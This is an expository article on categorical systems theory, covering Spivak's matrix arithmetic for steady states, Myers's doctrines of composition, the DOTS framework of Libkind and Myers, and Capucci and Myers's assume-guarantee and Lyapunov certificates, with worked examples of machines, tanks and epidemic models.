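The relation that a lens imposes is a span from $\mathrm{Ch}(A)$ to $\mathrm{Ch}(A')$, which is a matrix of sets, here with at most one element in each entry. The behaviours of $S$ form a row of sets indexed by $\mathrm{Ch}(A)$. Multiplying this row by the matrix gives the behaviours of the wired system.

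The idea comes from Spivak's *The steady states of coupled dynamical systems compose according to matrix arithmetic* (2015), which treats the case of steady states. Spivak gives each machine a matrix with a row for every input and a column for every output. Each entry counts the states that the row's input leaves fixed and that produce the column's output.

Two small machines illustrate the method. Machine 1 has states 0, 1 and 2, with outputs 0, 0 and 1. Input 0 holds its state and input 1 sends it to state 2. Machine 2 has states 0 and 1, which it outputs. Input 0 holds its state and input 1 flips it. The steady-state matrices are

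$$M_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first row of $M_1$ is for input 0, which fixes all three states. Two of them show 0 and one shows 1. The second row is for input 1, which fixes only state 2, and that state shows 1.

Now connect them in series, so that the output of machine 1 is the input of machine 2. A pair $(s_1, s_2)$ is steady exactly when the outer input fixes $s_1$ and the output of $s_1$ fixes $s_2$. To count such pairs, we add up the possibilities for the signal between the machines, which is what matrix multiplication does:

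$$M_1 M_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Input 0 should therefore have four steady states, two for each output, and input 1 should have none. Listing all six states of the composite confirms this:

| State | Output | Next state, input 0 | Next state, input 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | (2, 0) |
| (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) | (2, 1) |
| (1, 0) | 0 | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| (1, 1) | 1 | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
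| (2, 0) | 0 | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| (2, 1) | 1 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |

The table also contains an orbit that alternates between (2, 0) and (2, 1), which the steady-state matrices do not include. We can find it by repeating the calculation with maps from a 2-cycle. The rows then stand for pairs of successive inputs and the columns for pairs of successive outputs, so the matrices are four by four.

Running machines in parallel corresponds to the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. Feedback corresponds to a partial trace, which sums the entries where the signal fed back equals the signal received. Spivak (2016) applies these rules in the talk notes *Calculating steady states of nonlinear dynamical systems using matrix arithmetic* to eight machines in a row, with a feedback wire from the last to the first. Six of the machines are identical, so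 their contribution is the sixth power of a two-by-two matrix. The combined system has $2 \times 3^6 \times 4 = 5832$ states. The matrix entries here are sets, so the calculation identifies the steady states as well as counting them. It finds sixteen under one outer input, two of which are also steady under the other.

### Why the representing system must expose its state

Only the representing system $C$ has to expose its full state. The system under study can have different states with the same output, as machine 1 does when it shows 0 in two states.

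To see why, suppose we hide the counting clock's display, so that it still counts but has only one output. To define a map from this clock to $S$, we now choose one output and one input of $S$, which must stay the same at every step. The twelve-hour clock keeps changing its display, so there is no such map to it. But if we put the twelve-hour clock in a box that hides the display, the box's output never changes, so there are twelve maps to the box, one for each starting hour. The whole system (the box) has twelve behaviours of this kind even though its part (the clock) has none, so the formula in the theorem fails.

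Capucci credits the draft's Theorem 5.3.3.1 with showing that the behaviours $C$ represents compose exactly under every wiring if the readout of $C$ is invertible, and adds the converse for generalized Moore machines. An invertible readout means that different states show different outputs and every output is shown by some state. If the readout is not invertible, compatible behaviours of the parts still give behaviours of the whole, but the resulting list may be incomplete or contain duplicates.

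### Trajectories of random systems

The counting clock doesn't work for systems that change at random. Its next state is certain, so a map from it can only follow a system whose next state is also certain. Wang (2025), in *Nondeterministic Behaviours in Double Categorical Systems Theory*, points to a discussion of such difficulties in Section 3.5 of the draft and regards the question as open.

Part of the difficulty is deciding what a random trajectory should record. A coin tossed once and left on the table has a one-half chance of being heads at each moment, and so does a coin tossed again every minute, but the first coin never changes. Wang therefore requires a trajectory to contain the joint probabilities of states at different times.

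Lynch and colleagues solve the problem for stochastic systems with a different clock. In the simpler of their two versions, the clock's state is a list of random seeds, and each tick adds another. A map from this clock assigns a state to every list, and adding a random seed must lead to each next state with the probability given by the update. For the worn a.m./p.m. switch, the seeds could be random numbers between 0 and 1, with the switch sticking at 11 whenever the newest seed is below 0.01. This clock exposes its whole state, so the composition theorem applies to wiring.

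Running random systems in parallel is harder. If two worn switches use the same seeds, they always stick at the same time, but in their parallel product they stick independently. A pair of behaviours, one from each switch, therefore need not be a behaviour of the product. Wang's construction tracks every source of randomness and combines the trajectories of the parts by assuming that they are independent given the signals the parts share.

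### Solving by parts is not always easier

The theorem guarantees that solving the parts separately loses nothing, but not that it saves any effort. For any predation rate $\beta(t)$, the rabbit equation has the solution $R(t) = R(0)\, e^{\int_0^t (\alpha - \beta)}$, and the foxes have a similar one. The wiring then sets $\beta = cF$ and $\gamma = dR$, which leaves

$$R(t) = R(0)\, e^{\int_0^t (\alpha - cF)}, \qquad F(t) = F(0)\, e^{\int_0^t (dR - \delta)}.$$

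Each formula depends on the solution to the other. The theorem ensures that the pairs satisfying both are exactly the solutions of the Lotka-Volterra equations, but those pairs still have to be found.

For steady states, the matrix can be much smaller than the full table of updates. Spivak considers a network of six neurons with three states each and four outer input wires that carry two possible signals each. The full table needs about 11,700 rows, but the steady-state matrix is only 16 by 16. Adding neurons inside the network makes the table much longer but leaves the final matrix the same size. Each new two-signal outer input wire, however, doubles the number of rows in the matrix. Longer behaviours also need larger matrices. With $k$ possible inputs, the matrix for cycles of length $n$ has $k^n$ rows, and the matrix for trajectories has infinitely many.

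Myers hoped the method would speed up the numerical solution of large systems with many repeated parts, since each kind of part would need solving only once. In his June 2020 slides, he lists this under future work and asks, "does this work?"

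## Doctrines of composition and the draft's later use

A lens joins systems by letting the outputs of some parts set the inputs of others. This works for a model of rabbits and foxes, but a resistor has no obvious input, because its law $V_1 - V_2 = 2I$ relates the potentials to the current without making either the cause of the other. In his 2023 slides, Myers therefore distinguishes three doctrines of composition, or general ways of joining systems: setting parameters, sharing variables and plugging ports together.

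### Sharing variables

The control theorist Jan Willems described a system by its trajectories and the variables they expose, without dividing those variables into inputs and outputs. Joining two systems then means setting some variables of one equal to variables of the other.

A cart on a straight track exposes its position $x$ and the net force $f$ on it, and its trajectories are the pairs of functions of time with $m\ddot{x} = f$. If we bolt two carts together and measure each position from a suitable point, then they share a position $x = x_1 = x_2$. The forces the carts exert on each other cancel, so the outside force on the pair is $f = f_1 + f_2$. Adding the two equations gives $(m_1 + m_2)\ddot{x} = f$. For carts of 2 and 3 kilograms, an outside force of 10 newtons produces an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared.

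The bolt is a span, a set with a function to each of two others:

$$(x, f_1, x, f_2) \;\leftarrow\; (x, f_1, f_2) \;\rightarrow\; (x, f_1 + f_2).$$

The left function gives the variables of the separate carts, and the right function gives the variables of the pair. To compose, we keep the trajectories of the separate carts whose variables match some triple in the middle.

A lens can't do this because it doesn't change the states of the parallel product. Two carts wired by a lens would still have states in which their positions differ, which the bolt rules out.

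### Plugging ports

In a Petri net, each reaction, or transition, consumes some species and produces others. Libkind and Myers use two small nets from epidemiology. In the infection net, one transition consumes a susceptible person $S$ and an infected person $I$ and produces two infected people. In the recovery net, one transition consumes $I$ and produces a recovered person $R$. To make a net open, the modeller gives it ports and attaches each port to a species. The infection net has ports for $S$ and $I$, and the recovery net has ports for $I$ and $R$.

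A cospan joins them. It is a pair of functions into the same set, $M \to J \leftarrow N$, where $M$ contains the ports of the parts, $N$ contains the ports of the whole, and $J$ contains the junctions where the ports meet. In this example $M$ has four ports and $J$ has three junctions. The two ports for infected people go to the same junction, so the composite net merges their species and leaves everything else separate. The result is a diagram of the standard SIR model, with three species and two transitions. It needs rates before it can be used to make predictions.

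The same drawing can also describe shared variables. Assigning a real number to each junction gives every port the number at its junction, which turns the cospan into a span $\mathbb{R}^M \leftarrow \mathbb{R}^J \rightarrow \mathbb{R}^N$. Myers's slides therefore use one kind of picture, the "bubble diagram", for both doctrines. The bolt needs more than a bubble diagram because it adds two forces, much as the lens for rabbits and foxes needed boxes that multiply.

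| Doctrine | Interface | Joined by | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter setting | parameters and exposed variables | lenses | Moore machines, Markov decision processes, differential equations |
| Variable sharing | exposed variables | spans | Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, Willems's behaviours |
| Port plugging | exposed ports | cospans | Petri nets, circuits, stock-flow models |

### From setting parameters to sharing variables

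A modeller often starts with differential equations that have parameters and ends with their solutions. Corollary 6.3 of Myers's 2020 abstract shows that this step carries parameter setting into variable sharing. A lens $\binom{w^\sharp}{w}$ becomes the span

$$\big(o,\ w^\sharp(o, i')\big) \;\leftarrow\; (o, i') \;\rightarrow\; \big(w(o),\ i'\big),$$

where $o$ and $i'$ are now functions of time.

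For the rabbits and foxes, the middle of the span contains six functions: $R$, $F$, $\alpha$, $c$, $d$ and $\delta$. The left function computes $\beta = cF$ and $\gamma = dR$, and the right function leaves all six as they are. Sharing variables selects the solutions of the separate equations in which $\beta$ and $\gamma$ have these values, and these are the solutions of the Lotka-Volterra equations.

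The composition theorem already ensures that, for solutions of any one length, solving then substituting agrees with substituting then solving. The corollary adds the relations between solutions of different lengths, using the "behavior types" of Patrick Schultz and David Spivak. A behaviour type has a set of behaviours for every length of time and a rule for cutting a long behaviour into shorter ones. Behaviours that agree where they overlap must also glue together into exactly one longer behaviour. Solutions are represented by clocks, and a shorter clock maps into a longer one by starting partway through. Composing a solution with this map cuts it to the shorter length. Solutions also glue, because a function satisfies a differential equation if it does so near every moment. Myers only sketches this proof.

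The translation works in only one direction, because a set of solutions doesn't record which variables were inputs, and some spans, such as the bolt, don't come from lenses. According to the 2023 slides, compositionality theorems generally map into the variable-sharing doctrine, so Willems's approach is a common target for other theories. Libkind and Myers plan to make this precise by showing that every representable feature of a systems theory gives a translation, sometimes only a partial one, into a theory of Willems's kind.

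### Two meanings of "doctrine"

In the 2020 abstract, deterministic automata, Markov decision processes and differential equations belong to three different doctrines. In his slides from July 2020, Myers describes a doctrine as a choice of answers to questions about a system's dynamics, such as whether the dynamics are deterministic or random.

All three now belong to a single doctrine, parameter setting. Libkind and Myers rename what the draft calls a "theory of dynamical systems" to "tangency", because the other doctrines have theories of their own. The 2023 slides fall between the draft and the 2025 paper, and their terminology can be confusing. They informally introduce a doctrine as a set of answers to six questions, such as what a system is, what its interface is and how systems compose. The 2025 paper uses almost the same six questions to define a *systems theory*, which is one level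 below a doctrine.

In the 2025 sense, a doctrine is a construction that turns some mathematical data into a systems theory. For parameter setting, the data are a tangency; for variable sharing, a category in which we can match variables; and for port plugging, a category in which we can glue. The construction is functorial, so a translation between two sets of data gives a translation between the two systems theories. The Euler method is a map between tangencies, so it is compatible with every lens and needs no separate proof for each wiring. Libkind and Myers deliberately keep the definition minimal and use it to organise examples, without developing a theory of doctrines.

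### Modules of systems

Libkind and Myers rebuild the draft's framework as the double operadic theory of systems (DOTS). Its central notion is a module of systems. In algebra, a module is a collection that a ring acts on, in the way that numbers act on vectors by scaling them. Here the things that act are interactions, such as lenses or cospans, and they act on systems by joining them. A module of systems consists of:

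- a double category whose objects are interfaces, whose two kinds of arrow are interactions and interface maps, and whose squares record when these are compatible;
- a category of systems and maps between systems;
- a functor that gives each system its interface and each map of systems its interface map;
- an action, by which an interaction from $A$ to $B$ turns a system with interface $A$ into one with interface $B$.

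Both the interactions and the systems also have a parallel product, so one interaction can join several systems.

The action applies to maps as well as to systems. In the SIS model, recovered people can catch the disease again, so there are only the species $S$ and $I$, and recovery turns $I$ back into $S$. Libkind and Myers give a map from the SIR model to the SIS model that sends both $S$ and $R$ to $S$. Both models consist of the same infection and recovery nets and differ only in their wiring, since the SIS wiring has a single junction for $S$ and $R$. The map between the wirings that merges those junctions, together with the identity maps on the two nets, gives the map between the models.

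Earlier frameworks each lacked some of this. An algebra for an operad assigns a set of systems to every interface and an operation on those sets to every wiring pattern, but it has no maps between systems. Baez and colleagues replaced the sets with categories, which adds maps, but only between systems with the same interface. Their version excludes the map above, because the SIR model has three ports and the SIS model has two. It also excludes most trajectories, because a clock rarely has the same interface as the system it maps into.

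In the other tradition, process theories, a system is an arrow from an input interface to an output interface, and systems compose end to end. Kenny Courser's thesis, related to his joint work with Baez on cospans, uses double categories, which allow maps between systems with different interfaces. Libkind and Myers object that this approach obscures the pattern that joins the systems and assumes that every interface divides cleanly into inputs and outputs.

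The infection net illustrates this. To compose it as a process with the recovery net, a modeller might put $S$ on the left and $I$ on the right, although neither is physically an input. The composite then exposes $S$ and $R$ but hides $I$, unless the modeller gives the infection net a second port for infected people. In DOTS, the net has one undivided set of ports, and a separate cospan specifies what to join and what to expose.

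For Petri nets and circuits, this difference affects how the theory is organised more than what it can do. Libkind and Myers have a general construction that takes a double category of processes satisfying a mild condition, treats the arrows out of its unit object as systems, and lets the other arrows act on them. The cospan approach can therefore be carried out within DOTS. Separating systems from the arrows that act on them matters more for Moore machines, because those systems have states, unlike the lenses that compose them.

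Although the name refers to double operads, Libkind and Myers work with modules because they are easier to construct than algebras for double operads. They leave the exact relation between the two as a conjecture.

### Assumptions and guarantees

The most developed recent use of these ideas is Capucci and Myers's April 2026 paper on checking that a large system is safe. It builds on assume-guarantee reasoning, which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli introduced in the 1980s. A component usually can't be safe in every environment, so an engineer states assumptions about its inputs and what is guaranteed about its outputs when those assumptions hold.

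Let $\varphi(s)$ mean that state $s$ is safe, $\alpha(i)$ that input $i$ satisfies the assumption, and $\gamma(o)$ that output $o$ satisfies the guarantee. For a Moore machine with readout $r$ and update $u$, Capucci and Myers require

$$\varphi(s) \land \alpha(i) \Rightarrow \varphi(u(s, i)), \qquad \varphi(s) \Rightarrow \gamma(r(s)).$$

So a safe state and an acceptable input lead to another safe state, and a safe state always produces an acceptable output.

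For example, suppose a tank drains half its contents at each step and receives $i$ litres, so its level goes from $x$ to $x/2 + i$. It displays its outflow, $x/2$. A level is safe if it is at most 10 litres, and the inflow is assumed to be at most 5. Starting from a safe level, the next level is at most $5 + 5 = 10$, and the outflow is guaranteed to be at most 5.

The two conditions have almost the same form as the update and the readout. Capucci and Myers make the correspondence exact by using sets with a predicate, and functions that send elements satisfying one predicate to elements satisfying the other. A Moore machine built from these is exactly a machine with a valid certificate. A wiring pattern can also have a certificate, which requires that the parts' guarantees, together with the assumption about the outside, imply the parts' assumptions, and that the parts' guarantees imply the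 guarantee of the whole. If every part and the wiring have certificates, composing the lenses gives a certificate for the composite.

If the tank's outflow feeds a second, identical tank, the pair is safe whenever the outer inflow is at most 5 litres, because the first tank's outflow is then guaranteed to be at most 5, as the second tank's certificate assumes. If the second tank could hold only 8 litres, its certificate would have to assume an inflow of at most 4, and the certificate for the wiring would fail. The second tank could actually overflow in this case, since with 10 litres in the first tank and 8 in the second, the second tank's next level would be $4 + 5 = 9$. Limiting the outer inflow to 4 and the first tank to 8 litres would make the certificate valid again.

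The reasoning is not circular even when feedback makes the parts' assumptions rest on one another's guarantees, because a part's guarantee depends only on its present state, and its assumption is needed only to show that its next state is safe. If all parts start safe, their present guarantees justify their present assumptions, so all parts are safe at the next step.

Under a further rule, if a detailed model maps to a coarse model that has a certificate, the detailed model inherits the certificate, and a detailed state counts as safe when its coarse version is. To make this work for all charts, Capucci and Myers let the assumption depend on the current output as well as on the input. Their paper gives the algebra but no software, and covers only properties of single states. They leave requirements such as "the pump eventually restarts" to future work.

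### Lyapunov functions and slack

For differential equations, engineers often want more than safety. They want the system to return towards an equilibrium after a disturbance, with any remaining error limited by the size of the input. Control theorists call this input-to-state stability. Solving the equations is one way to check it, but usually a hard one. A Lyapunov function avoids that. It is a function $\varphi$ of the state, zero only at the equilibrium, that satisfies an inequality such as

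$$\frac{d}{dt}\varphi(x) \le \alpha(a) - \kappa(\varphi(x)),$$

where $a$ is the input and $\kappa$ is zero at zero and strictly increasing. Unless the input pushes it up, $\varphi$ must fall. Capucci and Myers treat $\varphi$ as a numerical version of the safety predicate and $\alpha$ as a numerical assumption.

Take $dx/dt = -x + a$ and $\varphi = x^2$. The rate of change of $\varphi$ is $-2x^2 + 2xa$, which is at most $a^2 - x^2$, so the inequality holds. Now let $x$ drive a second system, $dy/dt = -y + x$, with $\psi = y^2$. By the same calculation, $\psi$ changes at a rate of at most $x^2 - y^2$. Adding the two bounds gives a bound of $a^2 - y^2$ on the rate of change of $\varphi + \psi$. The $x^2$ terms cancel, so this bound no longer shows that $x$ returns to zero.

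Using $\psi = y^2/2$ instead solves the problem. The sum $\varphi + \psi$ then changes at a rate of at most

$$a^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}x^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}y^2 \;\le\; a^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}(\varphi + \psi),$$

so the pair is stable. Connecting the systems has used up half of the guaranteed decay. Capucci and Myers call the amount that a wiring uses its slack. Slacks add when wirings compose, so two wirings that each use half would leave nothing. Yes-or-no certificates have no such cost. With Lyapunov functions, the engineer has to check that enough decay remains at the end.

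Capucci and Myers write that slack "cannot be accounted for in any way in a lens construction". A lens consists of two functions and cannot record a quantity that accumulates as wirings compose. Inequalities cause a second problem. One Lyapunov function can be larger than another everywhere without rising faster, so an ordering that compares both values and rates of change does not behave as a tangency requires. They therefore construct the double category of certified lenses by hand. The result is still a collection of systems with interactions acting on it, as in DOTS, but no tangency generates it. The example favours the 2025 framework over the draft's narrower one, but it also means that the general theorem in the first half of their paper doesn't cover their main application to control.

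### Other uses of the draft

Later papers mostly cite the draft as a textbook. Libkind and Myers refer readers to its first three chapters for deterministic machines, nondeterministic machines and behaviours, respectively. They also intend to extend its fifth chapter, on representable maps of systems theories. Capucci and Myers cite the third chapter for examples of maps between machines.

Capucci has used the draft more broadly. In a 2022 talk on cybernetic systems, he asks what such systems are and what an observer can learn about them, and names the draft as the framework for answering both questions. In a March 2025 talk, he credits the whole approach to Myers's abstract and draft, but also presents it as a distillation of older work, including coalgebraic automata theory and the operads of wiring diagrams. He also keeps public *Notes on categorical systems theory* under the username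 mattecapu (2023). In *Symbolic presentations of dynamical systems*, Lynch (2023) cites a 2022 work by Myers, probably the draft, for the theory of open dynamical systems, and points to AlgebraicDynamics, a software package for building them.

By 2024, a meeting page from the research community LocalCharts listed double operadic systems theory as under development by Capucci and Myers, and included systems that mix continuous change and sudden jumps among the open topics. In *Towards a Foundation for General Systems Theory*, his slides for a 2025 category theory conference, Myers gives the project three tasks: designing complex systems, analysing their behaviour, and specifying what they should do and checking that they do it. The draft is mainly about the first two, and the assume-guarantee paper is a start on the third.

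The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has paid for much of this later work through its Safeguarded AI programme, which aims to provide mathematical guarantees that AI systems are safe. Libkind and Myers acknowledge ARIA's funding for the DOTS paper, and Capucci and Myers each had a separate ARIA grant for their joint paper.
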